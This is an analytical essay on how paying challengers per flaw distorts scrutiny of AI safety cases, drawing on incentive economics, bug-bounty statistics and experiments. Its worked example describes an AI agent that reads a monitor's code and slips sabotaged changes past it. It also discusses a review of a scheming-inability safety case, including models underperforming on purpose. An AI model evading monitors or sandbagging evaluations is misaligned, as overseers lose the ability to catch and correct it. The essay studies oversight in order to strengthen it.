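# Defeater inflation: trivial objections when challengers are paid per flaw

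## Safety cases, defeaters and pay per flaw

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear energy write them for the regulator or manager who decides whether a system may operate. Developers of the most capable AI models have also taken up the practice, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that it is becoming more prominent in their safety policies and in international research agendas.

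The developer usually writes the safety case for its own system and wants to conclude that the system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) accept that bias and propose to balance it, much as a court lets the defence argue one side because a prosecutor will argue the other. They recommend that the people who wrote the case search it for weaknesses first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it, and then by outsiders, such as independent researchers in bug-bounty programmes. A bug bounty is a software company's standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw in its products, and a developer can make a similar offer for flaws in a safety argument.

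A defeater is an objection that, if it holds, undermines a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in a safety case. A challenger is a person or team, usually from outside the developer, who looks for flaws in a safety case on request. Paying challengers for each defeater is appealing because the developer pays only for results. It also allows defeater inflation, in which the number or claimed seriousness of objections grows without matching growth in what they reveal.

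### A small safety case and its weak points

Few safety cases are public together with the objections to them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched twenty years of literature, added arguments of their own about small drones, and ended with six safety arguments from ten papers. A made-up case shows the parts more plainly. Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent change its internal software without a person approving each change. Its argument runs:

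- Top claim: the agent is safe enough to change internal software without human approval of each change.
- First supporting claim: an automatic monitor stops nearly all sabotaged code before it runs.
- Second supporting claim: engineers can reverse any change within an hour.
- Test result, offered for the first supporting claim: the monitor stopped 194 of 200 sabotaged changes that security staff had written. The company had set the pass mark at 95 percent.

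*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they put in doubt. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim, such as a change last year that wiped a database, which engineers needed two days to restore. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the monitor's builders had tuned it on some of the 200 test changes, so its score is too high. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from evidence to conclusion, even if the evidence is sound. For example, people wrote the test changes, and sabotage by an AI agent may look different.

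The inference from the supporting claims to the top claim can fail in the same way. If a change sends customer records to an outside address, engineers might reverse it within minutes, but the records would already have leaked. The top claim could then be false even if both supporting claims held almost perfectly.

How an open objection affects a safety case depends on the method. In Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking such arguments, an uninvestigated doubt leaves the claim or step it points to "unsupported", and this status passes upward to the top claim, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. The developer can refute the defeater, change the argument or the system to remove the problem, or accept what remains as a residual risk if it is small enough. The supporting software is built on the assumption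 that a defeater, if true, defeats its target, so people must judge whether it does. If someone registers a misprint as a defeater, it therefore holds the case open just as a worthless trial does, until somebody deals with it.

### Five objections

Now suppose the company pays challengers for flaws, and five reports come in.

- "The trial says little about this agent." The people who wrote the 200 test changes had never seen the monitor's code. The agent will work in the same code base and can read it. The challenger spent weeks rebuilding the trial with that access, and the agent slipped most of its sabotage past the monitor. The first supporting claim falls, and the plan to drop human approval falls with it. This is a deep flaw: a real flaw, usually costly to find, that would change a main claim or a decision.
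- "The summary gives the monitor's success rate as 98 percent." It should be 97. The pass mark was 95, so nothing else moves. This is a trivial flaw: a real flaw whose correction would not change any decision about the system.
- "The trial included no sabotage of the login system." It included thirty such changes, and the challenger had not opened the appendix. This is an invalid report: a reported flaw that does not exist, has no relevant effect or is out of scope.
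- "Critical: at night only one engineer is on call, reversal could take two hours, and the entire safety case collapses." The roster problem is real and worth fixing, and the company can fix it by running the agent only during the day. The label is wrong. This is severity inflation: presenting a flaw as more serious than it is.
- "At weekends only one engineer is on call." The cause is the same thin roster. This is splitting: reporting one underlying flaw as several in order to be paid several times.

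*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers' check of the argument's logic produced 20 defeaters, ten of which they marked as already noted by Google DeepMind. They marked one of those ten as the same underlying issue as another entry, because the same doubt (the model might underperform on purpose, or testers might fail to draw out its abilities) applied to two separate sets of tests. The reviewers were not paid per defeater, and the repetition came from going through the argument claim by claim. In a paid programme, the same two entries could come from a careful reviewer or from someone splitting one objection to earn more, and a reader could not tell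 which from the text alone.

Severity is also hard to judge, because it depends on the rest of the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an example safety case and notes that many would be fatal to an argument that relied only on the model's inability. They matter less in that example because the case also relies on oversight and other safeguards. A challenger who studies only one branch of an argument can therefore overrate a flaw in good faith.

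### From report to payment

Under pay per flaw, a challenger first submits a written report that names the faulty claim or evidence and explains what is wrong with it. Challengers fund their own search, so someone who spends a month examining the monitor and finds it sound usually earns nothing.

The next step is triage, an initial check of which reports deserve full review. The developer's staff, or a firm it hires, throw out invalid reports and merge duplicates. The developer has to do or pay for this work on every report, including the worthless ones, and refuting a report can take far more effort than writing it. The complaint about the login system took its author a few minutes to write, but the person who refuted it had to go through the trial records.

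A reviewer then rates the severity of the remaining objections. In ordinary software, a researcher can often demonstrate a security flaw by using it to break in, which gives the reviewer concrete evidence. A gap in an inference can't be demonstrated this way, so the reviewer has to judge how much of the argument would fail if the objection held. That judgment requires knowledge of the whole case and leaves plenty to dispute.

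Payment comes last, either at a flat price per flaw or with severity weighting, which pays more for flaws the reviewer judges more serious. The developer also pays for the repair, which may mean correcting a digit or running a new trial and delaying the launch. The harm from any flaw that everyone missed falls on people outside the transaction, such as customers whose records the agent can reach.

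At a flat $500 per accepted flaw, the misprint and the two roster reports earn $1,500 for perhaps an afternoon's work, or $1,000 if triage merges the two roster reports. The deep flaw earns $500 for several weeks' work. Calling a flaw "critical" raises the payment only under severity weighting. The dollar figures are invented, but serious searching does take a lot of work. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and produced a single round of criticism with no replies.

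### Two halves of one failure

Defeater inflation harms the work of both challengers and the developer. Challengers shift their effort to objections that are easy to find, for reasons economists have modelled in other kinds of work, and the developer shifts attention to objections that are easy to close.

A serious flaw can go unreported, or it can be reported and left unaddressed. If challengers look only for misprints, a conscientious developer will answer every report and never hear about the agent's access to the monitor. If a challenger does report it, the developer may still leave it in the queue while staff clear 39 smaller items, because those take an hour each and this one could stop the launch. An auditor can discover the second problem by reading the list of open items, but the first is more worrying because it doesn't appear there.

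Barrett, Fox and colleagues list low effort among the reasons to address a defeater early, along with a high chance that it will hold. This is sensible for a team that will finish its list, since under their rule the top claim stays unsupported until the team has resolved every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But when the launch date is fixed and the list keeps growing, the hard defeaters are left over, and the team is tempted to relabel them as acceptable risks.

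In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related problem, "defeater hacking", which is the strategic omission, misclassification or selective inclusion of defeaters to make a case look robust. They warn that practitioners may work on low-impact issues while overlooking systemic ones, though they present this as a risk and did not measure how often it happens. Their concern is with the people who build and manage a safety case. Paid challengers would add low-impact issues from outside, so a developer could end up with a list that makes its case look robust without having tried to assemble one.

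### Why a long list looks like a thorough review

Part of the trouble is that counting answered objections has a rationale. Goodenough and colleagues argue that a claim deserves confidence to the extent that someone has identified and eliminated reasons to doubt it. They write this confidence as *i*|*n*, read "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of doubts identified and *i* the number eliminated. In their example, about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, four of six doubts have been eliminated, so confidence is 4|6.

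In the AI agent example, the company's score is 0|1 when the deep flaw is the only objection on file. If challengers report 39 trivial flaws and the company corrects them all, the score becomes 39|40, even though neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

Goodenough and colleagues insist that 39|40 is not a fraction, and they would not read it as near-certainty. They care mainly about the doubts that remain and whether those are important enough to deserve more work. But a manager short of time before a launch may well read it as a fraction, and even a bare count of the remaining doubts includes the deep flaw as only one item.

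The notation originally had a safeguard. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces it to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used *i*|*n* to rank scientific hypotheses. Cohen ordered the tests, starting with the circumstance most likely to prove a hypothesis of that type false, and each later test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that failed the first test therefore scored zero, however well it might have done on milder tests. Under that rule the company's score would be 0|40. Cohen rejected simply counting the trials passed, partly because one trial can be worth more than several others. For example, whether a bird is mating probably affects its plumage more than the temperature does. Repeating a test could not raise the rank either, which would solve the problem of splitting. Graydon concludes that the count used in safety cases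 is a new measure that needs a new name, and that nobody should rely on it until its validity has been studied.

### What small objections are good for

None of this makes small objections worthless. Small doubts add up, for one thing. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and asked how sure one must be of each to be 95 percent sure of the whole. If the components are independent, the confidence *p* in each must satisfy *p*⁷ = 0.95, which gives about 99.3 percent. A doubt of two or three percent about each component, hardly worth a meeting on its own, would sink the fragment. (This is a defence of minor doubts. Correcting a misprint removes no doubt at all.)

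Several small objections can also share an underlying cause. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's situational awareness, roughly its grasp of its own circumstances, with eleven tasks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues noticed that nine of them were variations on one pattern, in which the model must realise that it has to modify a configuration file. An objection that any one of these tasks was narrow would have been minor. Together, nine such objections show that the tests covered far less than their number suggested, and a triager who merged them as duplicates and paid for one might have missed this. The reviewers' broader criticism of the evaluations also rested on a combination of weaknesses, and they said that no single weak evaluation was the central problem.

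People new to a safety case probably begin with its surface features, though good evidence on this is hard to find. Bloomfield and colleagues expect evaluators to raise some defeaters just to get an explanation or check their own understanding. Some of the six people who reviewed the Google DeepMind case had not worked on safety cases before, and the more experienced members clearly noticed more on first reading. Yet when the team went back to those first impressions at the end of the project, it found a few significant points that its structured review had never developed. One was that the argument covered whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

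## Theory: what a challenger paid per flaw will look for

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how paying people for countable results distorts their effort, mostly in factories, schools and sales forces. Their reasoning also applies to challengers, with a few changes.

### Work that the payer can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In such jobs, pay influences what people work on as well as how hard they work. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill whatever the tests covered and to neglect curiosity, reasoning and writing. Another example is a factory that pays by the piece. If quality is hard to measure, workers may produce more pieces but make them less well.

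Their model gives the best piece rate when an employer can count one activity and can't observe the other at all. With some of the symbols grouped together, it is:

α = (B₁ − *k*B₂) / (1 + *R*)

Here α is the pay per unit of counted work. B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of counted work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unobserved work. The worker drops *k* units of unobserved work for each extra unit of counted work. *R* grows with the worker's dislike of risk and with the noise in the count, and is zero for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

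A challenger's counted activity is quick searching for anything that will pass triage, and the unobserved activity is slow work on the steps the argument depends on. Suppose an extra hour of quick searching is worth $50 to the developer, an extra hour of slow work is worth $400, and each extra hour of quick searching displaces half an hour of slow work. The numerator is then 50 − 0.5 × 400 = −150. The best rate is negative, so a developer who can't charge people for finding flaws should pay nothing per flaw.

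Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a case where the unobserved activity is essential. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into these. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all effort into speed. If the homeowner pays a fixed sum, the contractor has no reason to favor either activity and will divide the time as asked. The fixed sum is the better contract even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

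That result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. This is plausible for a small team of named reviewers who meet the developer every week, but not for an open call to strangers, where a fixed fee would attract anyone able to fill in the form. So the theory gives a fairly strong reason to hire reviewers on fixed pay, but much less guidance to a developer who wants a crowd.

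The sign of *k* also matters. If counted work makes the other kind easier, *k* is negative and paying for the count helps both. A challenger who checks every figure in a safety case will learn how its parts fit together, so for the first day or two, paying for misprints may be a cheap way to fund that learning. After that, the two kinds of search probably compete for the challenger's time.

George Baker reached a related conclusion in a 1992 model. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the employer pays based on an imperfect proxy for the worker's contribution and can't tell what circumstances the worker faced. The worker therefore puts effort into whatever raises the proxy, and the employer does best to weaken the incentive. This result holds even if the worker isn't risk-averse. Similarly, a challenger who has spent a morning with the monitor's code may know that it is likely to contain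 a serious problem, while the developer sees only that the morning produced no reports.

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks, so restrictions can replace bonuses where performance is hard to measure. This supports a cap on trivial flaws. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be right to forbid a task that is worth more per hour than one the employer allows, if people would be tempted to spend too long on it. A developer could therefore have good reason to impose the cap even if every correction is worth something.

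They also find that when two people share the work, one should get all the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other should get the tasks that are hard to measure. A developer could pay one group per item to check figures and citations, and pay another a fixed fee to attack the inferences. But if the second group can also earn money for finding misprints, its members will again have a reason to look for those instead.

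### Forty hours

An example with invented figures shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a challenger has 40 hours, and the developer pays $500 for any accepted flaw. Trivial flaws are plentiful and take two hours each to find and write up. Searching for a deep flaw takes 40 hours and succeeds one time in four.

Twenty trivial flaws earn $10,000, or $250 an hour. The deep search earns $500 a quarter of the time, which is $125 on average for the whole week, or about $3 an hour. For the deep search to match the trivial work, its prize *P* would have to satisfy

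0.25 × *P* = $10,000

so *P* = $40,000, or 80 times the price of a trivial flaw. More generally, let a trivial flaw take *s* hours and earn *b*, and let a deep search take *T* hours and succeed with probability *p*. The deep search pays better when

*P*/*b* > *T*/(*p* × *s*) = 40/(0.25 × 2) = 80.

The extra time accounts for a factor of 20 and the risk of finding nothing for a factor of four. A challenger who dislikes risk would want a ratio above 80. Shortening the deep search would lower the ratio without changing prices. If access to the code and the raw test records cut the search to 20 hours, the ratio would fall to 40.

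With severity weighting, the developer raises the payment for a deep flaw to $20,000 and leaves trivial flaws at $500. The deep search now earns $5,000 on average, or $125 an hour, which is still half of what misprints pay. This challenger therefore keeps looking for misprints, even though a deep flaw pays forty times as much. A more skilled challenger might switch. Someone whose deep searches succeed half the time would expect $10,000 and be indifferent between the two, so as the payment for deep flaws rises, the most skilled people switch first.

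A cap on trivial flaws can make the deep search worthwhile without changing the $20,000 prize. Suppose the developer accepts at most three trivial flaws from each challenger. Finding them takes six hours and earns $1,500, but the 34 hours left in the week are too few for a complete deep search, which takes 40. The challenger can either continue the deep search into the next week or skip the trivial flaws and start it at once. Within a single week, skipping them earns $5,000 on average, compared with $1,500 for the trivial flaws alone.

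The cap works only in combination with the prize. At the flat price of $500, the 34 free hours would earn about $3 each in a deep search, and most people would rather stop working. Somebody also has to decide which flaws are trivial. A cap of three on reports of every kind would avoid that judgment, and at these prices it would work nearly as well, because a challenger gives up only $500 by using one of the three places for a deep flaw. But it would prevent someone who had found nine small weaknesses with one cause from reporting them all if they weren't allowed to file them together.

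### When the challenger has other work

People good enough to find deep flaws usually have other offers. If other work pays $150 an hour, 40 hours of it earns $6,000, while spending those hours on the deep search earns an expected $5,000. The challenger therefore files three misprints, which pay better than anything else, and then takes the other work instead of doing the deep search.

The developer could close the gap with a fee *F* for each search that fails:

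0.25 × $20,000 + 0.75 × *F* = $6,000

which gives *F* = $1,000/0.75, or about $1,333. Raising the prize to $24,000 would have the same effect on a challenger who cares only about averages, and would cost the developer the same $6,000 per search. Either way, the developer pays $24,000 for each deep flaw found, because it takes four searches on average to find one. Without the cap, the figure would be $40,000, since the deep search would have to beat misprints at $250 an hour instead of other work at $150.

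The fee has an advantage for challengers who dislike risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the compensation a worker needs for bearing risk is proportional to the variance of the worker's income. The difference in a challenger's income between success and failure is $24,000 with the $24,000 prize but $18,667 with the smaller prize and the fee, which lowers the variance by about 40 percent.

The disadvantage is fraud. Suppose someone can fake a convincing record of a failed search in two hours. Those two hours would have earned $300 elsewhere. If the developer catches fakes with probability *q* and simply refuses to pay them, faking is unprofitable when

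(1 − *q*) × $1,333 < $300

so *q* must exceed 77.5 percent. If the challenger also had to post a deposit of $1,333 and lost it when caught, the condition would become (1 − *q*) × $1,333 − *q* × $1,333 < $300, and the required detection rate would fall to about 39 percent.

An honest person may also stop early. If the chance of success builds up evenly, each hour adds 0.625 percentage points. With the fee in place, finding the flaw is worth $18,667 more than not finding it, so an hour of searching is worth about $117, while other work pays $150. A challenger who could collect the fee after ten hours would do better to stop then. With a $24,000 prize and no fee, each hour of searching is worth $150, the same as other work, so the developer doesn't need to monitor hours. The fee therefore shares the risk of failure but requires the developer to check the work, and how programmes do that checking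 matters more than the exact size of the fee.

### If trivial flaws become cheaper

The two-hour figure is the assumption most likely to be out of date. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of producing candidate bugs, which gives reward programmes a reason to separate weak reports more sharply from those that save the recipient work. Suppose a trivial flaw now takes 12 minutes and everything else stays the same. A challenger could then earn $100,000 a week from trivial flaws, and a deep flaw would have to pay $400,000 to compete, 800 times as much as a trivial one.

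The cap is much more robust. Three trivial flaws still earn $1,500 and now take 36 minutes, so the challenger has more time left for the deep search. The fee works poorly if AI also cuts the time needed to fake a search to 12 minutes. The faker then gives up only $30 of other income, so the developer would have to catch almost 98 percent of fakes.

AI may speed up the deep search too. If that search took four hours instead of 40, with the same chance of success, the ratio would return to 80. The choice between the two depends on how much AI shortens one relative to the other, and the total volume of reports could grow a great deal without changing that ratio.

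The supply of trivial flaws is also limited, at least within one safety case. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied what happens in ordinary software as the easy finds run out, using rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations. The rate of discovery fell roughly in inverse proportion to the 0.4th power of time since launch, so a programme ten times as old produced discoveries at about 40 percent of the earlier rate. Later bugs paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the lower odds of finding one, and researchers moved to newly launched programmes.

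O'Hare and Shepherd (2020), in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, note that this leaves coverage incomplete and may give the organisation a false sense of security. The same movement would weaken a cap, because a challenger who reaches the limit on one safety case can use the same quick methods on another developer's case, unless that developer has a cap too.

### A model of invalid reports

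The example assumes that every report is true. Real programmes also receive invalid reports, and Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built a model of why. A hacker (their word for an outside security researcher) divides time between discovery and checking:

- *t* is the time spent on discovery, which produces *D*(*t*) potential flaws. Each extra hour produces fewer than the last.
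- Φ is the fraction of those that are real.
- *v* is the time spent on checking, which settles whether *I*(*v*) of the potential flaws are real.
- *b* is the average bounty for a valid report, and *W* is the value of an hour of the hacker's time.

The hacker reports everything that checking has confirmed, and also everything still unchecked. All the real flaws therefore reach the organisation, Φ*D*(*t*) in number, together with (1 − Φ)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*)) invalid reports. The hacker's utility is income minus the value of the time spent:

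*U*(hacker) = *b*Φ*D*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*)

The organisation gains an average value *V* from each valid report, pays the bounty, and spends *C* to process every report, valid or not. Its utility, summed over all types of hacker, is:

*U*(organisation) = (*V* − *b*)Φ*D*(*t*) − *C*[Φ*D*(*t*) + (1 − Φ)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*))]

Checking time enters the hacker's utility only as a cost. An hour of checking adds no valid reports, since the hacker would have submitted the real flaws anyway, and it uses up an hour worth *W*. The best choice of *v* is therefore zero, whatever the bounty. Raising *b* only makes hackers spend longer on discovery, which increases valid and invalid reports in the same proportion. The organisation bears the whole cost *C* of each invalid report.

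Laszka and colleagues compare three ways to change this. An accuracy threshold admits only hackers whose share of valid reports is at least α (a different α from the piece rate above). A rate threshold limits each hacker to ρ reports per period. The third, which they call a validation reward, could be a bonus for accuracy, but they model it as a deduction of δ for every invalid report.

Stuart Schechter earlier proposed making testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues object that this would keep many hackers from reporting at all. Their own deduction applies only to invalid reports.

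For their calculations, they set *V* = 10, *C* = 1, *W* = 1 and Φ = 0.2, with *D*(*t*) = ln(10*t* + 1) and *I*(*v*) = ln(20*v* + 1). Without any policy, the organisation does best with a bounty of 2.07. They first kept that bounty and one type of hacker. Then they added a second type, much slower at checking, with *I*(*v*) = ln(2.5*v* + 1), and let the organisation choose a new bounty.

| Policy | Gain, one type of hacker | Change in valid reports, one type | Gain, two types |
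|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% (at α = 0.74) | −24% | 31% |
| Rate threshold | 55% (at ρ = 0.2) | −34% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | −29% | 52% |

The gains are the increases in the organisation's utility that Laszka and colleagues report. The middle column comes from putting their parameters into their equations. Every policy reduces the number of valid reports, because checking takes time and makes the activity less rewarding. The organisation still gains because it no longer has to process four invalid reports for every valid one.

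With one type of hacker, a deduction δ of about 0.17, or 8 percent of a bounty, is enough to make checking everything the best choice. With two types, the validation reward does best because hackers who check quickly will check, while those who check slowly can accept the deduction instead. Under an accuracy threshold, both types must meet the same standard.

The rate threshold is fragile because it limits valid reports along with invalid ones. A limit of 0.2 lets hackers submit most of the real flaws they would find with careful work. At 0.1, they check everything and then run out of permitted reports, and the organisation ends up about 17 percent worse off than with no policy. At 0.4, the organisation still gains about 47 percent, so guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. The right limit depends on how many real flaws a careful hacker could find, which the organisation doesn't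 know. An accuracy threshold doesn't require that estimate, because a hacker who finds twice as many real flaws may submit twice as many reports.

### The rates at Bugcrowd and HackerOne

Laszka and colleagues cite figures from two platforms to show that invalid reports are a serious problem. At Bugcrowd, 34.5 percent of submissions to public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015 were invalid. At HackerOne, the share was 54 percent before the platform took measures against noise, and about 25 percent afterwards.

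These rates aren't directly comparable because Bugcrowd and HackerOne treated duplicates differently. Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) counts duplicates separately, and they made up another 39.5 percent of public submissions. HackerOne counted duplicates of real flaws as a kind of signal and duplicates of invalid reports as invalid. Bugcrowd's own figures are also inconsistent. According to eWEEK's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds*, the company later counted 14,857 invalid reports among the 32,437 it had received by March 2015, or 46 percent. That is higher than the first report's rates for both public programmes (34.5 percent) and invitation-only ones (26.3 percent), so no mixture of the two could produce it, and the company must have changed how it sorted or counted reports.

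HackerOne's fall is weaker evidence for caps and thresholds than it seems, because of the timing. The company introduced Reputation, a score based on each researcher's record, in October 2014, and says it added basic rate limits three months later. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, from July 2015, gives the share of reports in three groups at each stage. "Clear signal" means the organisation fixed the flaw. "Nominal signal" covers duplicates of fixed flaws and reports the organisation chose not to act on.

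| Stage | Clear signal | Nominal signal | Invalid (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Reputation | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| With Reputation | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| With rate limits added | 23% | 41% | 36% |

Of the 17-point drop in invalid reports, 14 points came with the score and three after the rate limits. The two stages may overlap, because HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* had already announced a link between a researcher's score and the number of reports allowed. There was also no comparison group, and the platform was growing quickly throughout.

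Signal Requirements, the feature that Laszka and colleagues model as an accuracy threshold, came later still. The invalid share had already fallen to 28 percent when HackerOne announced the feature in *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. If the share then reached about 25 percent, the accuracy threshold and the revised rate limit together account for roughly three points of the fall from 54 percent. The company did have a good reason to target individuals, because 10 percent of hackers were producing half of the remaining noise.

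Today's rules combine the threshold with a cap, an approach that Laszka and colleagues left for future work. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* lets an organisation set a minimum score between −1.0 and 7.0, based on each researcher's last 365 days. Researchers below the minimum get three trial reports, shared across all the programmes whose requirements they don't meet. If an organisation accepts one of these reports for action, the researcher gets the full three back. Someone who uses all three without success must wait 90 days. This makes the cap less fragile than a plain one, because a researcher who keeps finding real flaws never runs out of reports. The project behind Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, requires a score of at least 1.0 but admits new researchers who don't have a score yet.

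The size of the gains in the model also depends on the share of reports that are invalid. With Φ = 0.2, 80 percent of unchecked reports are invalid, far more than either platform recorded. If Φ rises to 0.46, to match HackerOne's 54 percent, and the other parameters and the best bounty without a policy stay the same, the validation reward improves on that bounty by only 6 or 7 percent. Laszka and colleagues say that their results remain qualitatively the same under other reasonable parameters. That may be true of the ranking, but the 69 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that 80 percent of discoveries are invalid.

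### One price for every valid report

A larger limitation for safety cases is that the model gives every valid report the same average value *V*, so a misprint counts as much as a flaw that would stop the launch. The model covers invalid reports but does not cover trivial flaws. A challenger who reports 20 real misprints has perfect accuracy and has nothing deducted.

Treating *V* as a constant also hides the loss when challengers stop looking for deep flaws. Suppose a corrected misprint is worth $100 to the developer and a deep flaw $100,000. If challengers submit 39 misprints and one deep flaw, the average valid report is worth about $2,600, and a $500 bounty seems well worth paying. If they then submit only misprints, the average falls to $100 and the developer loses $400 on every report it accepts, even though its accuracy statistics stay the same.

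An accuracy threshold could even make this worse, because misprints are easy to verify and deep objections are open to dispute. A challenger whose deep objections succeed half the time, and who must keep 74 percent of reports valid, needs to file nearly one misprint that is sure to be accepted for each deep objection to stay eligible. Under HackerOne's current rules, one accepted report of any severity also restores a researcher's trial reports.

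HackerOne's early figures are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. The share of invalid reports fell by 17 points, while the share with clear signal rose by nine and the share with nominal signal rose by eight. Some nominal reports described real issues that organisations decided not to fix, which are about the closest these statistics come to trivial flaws. But the category also includes duplicate reports of serious flaws, and HackerOne didn't publish separate figures for the two.

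Recognition, like money, can depend on the number of flaws a challenger reports. Bugcrowd's most prolific researcher had submitted 1,094 reports by mid-2015, with an acceptance rate of 4 percent and about $20 per valid report. The company suspected that the researcher was motivated by recognition, having earned 120 entries in programmes' halls of fame. The best-paid researcher had submitted 292 reports, at an average of $306 each. Bugcrowd's ongoing programmes already paid according to severity, so if the company guessed right about the motive, severity weighting had little effect on someone who valued the number of entries.

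*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) comes closer to the problem of trivial flaws because it includes a separate price for severe ones. In that model, the best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the harm an attacker could do and with the likelihood that severe flaws remain when the product goes on sale, so the vendor should offer less as testing makes the product safer. The best bounty is also lower when researchers gain reputation from the find.

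A challenger who can earn $150 an hour elsewhere, and who gets nothing for a failed search, needs a prize of $6,000/*p* to justify a 40-hour search, where *p* is the chance that it succeeds. That is $24,000 when one search in four succeeds and $120,000 when one in twenty does. As a safety case improves, searches succeed less often, so the prize needed to attract one rises, while the prize the developer should offer falls. Once the needed prize exceeds the offer, nobody searches for deep flaws under pay per flaw, and the developer can't tell whether challengers searched and found nothing or never searched.

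## Experiments: workers paid by quantity and AI critics rewarded for finding errors

Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that people paid for work that can be counted will neglect work that can't. This is hard to test on the job, because an employer who can measure the neglect can usually punish it too.

### Secret inspectors in five Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided the difficulty by measuring quality in secret. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions with 126 workers at five Fujian factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers did simple jobs such as packaging. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and kept no record of who had made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit, out of the workers' sight, and trace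 each defect to the worker who made it.

After a baseline round, every worker worked two more rounds of six to eight hours each. In one, the worker earned a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above baseline output. In the other, the worker received only a letter of encouragement. Half the workers had the bonus round first.

The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2 percent compared with the letter, but defects rose too. Workers made 0.9 percent of all possible defects at baseline, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. The rate with the bonus was a third higher than with the letter, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). A regression that compares workers with their own record in other rounds gives a larger and clearer increase of 72 percent.

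The factories still benefited, because output rose even after subtracting the defects. Safety cases may not benefit in the same way, because one missed deep flaw can outweigh many corrected misprints.

The effect depended on how the factory normally paid. Among workers on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and the defect rate by 97 percent. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7 percent and defects showed no significant change. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also finds a significant loss of quality only among the fixed-wage workers. I don't find the piece-rate result very reassuring, because the bonus barely changed how fast those workers worked and so had little chance to harm quality. They may also have started sacrificing quality for speed long before the experiment.

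### Studies in which quality held up

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies found a weak trade-off between quantity and quality, or none. They suspect this is because the workers in those studies knew that someone could observe the quality of their work. In one well-known case, a company paid workers for each car windscreen they installed but made them redo faulty installations at their own expense. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, a bonus for quantity did no measurable harm to quality on tasks where managers could observe it.

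Academic refereeing is the closest example to a challenger's work. The *Journal of Public Economics* paid some referees to submit their reports before the deadline. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

A developer can read every report a challenger files and usually knows who filed it, but can't see which parts of the argument the challenger never examined. If quality depends on visibility, paying per flaw should harm the depth of the search more than the quality of the individual reports.

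### Paying people to find planted typos

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs, to proofread articles for $0.50. Each article had 500 to 700 words and 20 planted typos. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Others learned they would get the extra dollar regardless.

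Both groups found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers with no extra pay. The conditional offer cost $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

This bonus rewarded coverage, so the experiment doesn't test pay per item. All typos counted equally, and the researchers measured only true typos found, so the results could not show a shift toward trivial errors or false corrections. The study is more useful on how to set a target. Workers who needed "at least 5 typos" for the bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who needed 25 percent of what others found, although the two targets are nearly the same when there are 20 typos. The first group didn't stop reading earlier. Perhaps the second group didn't know the total and guessed that they needed more than five.

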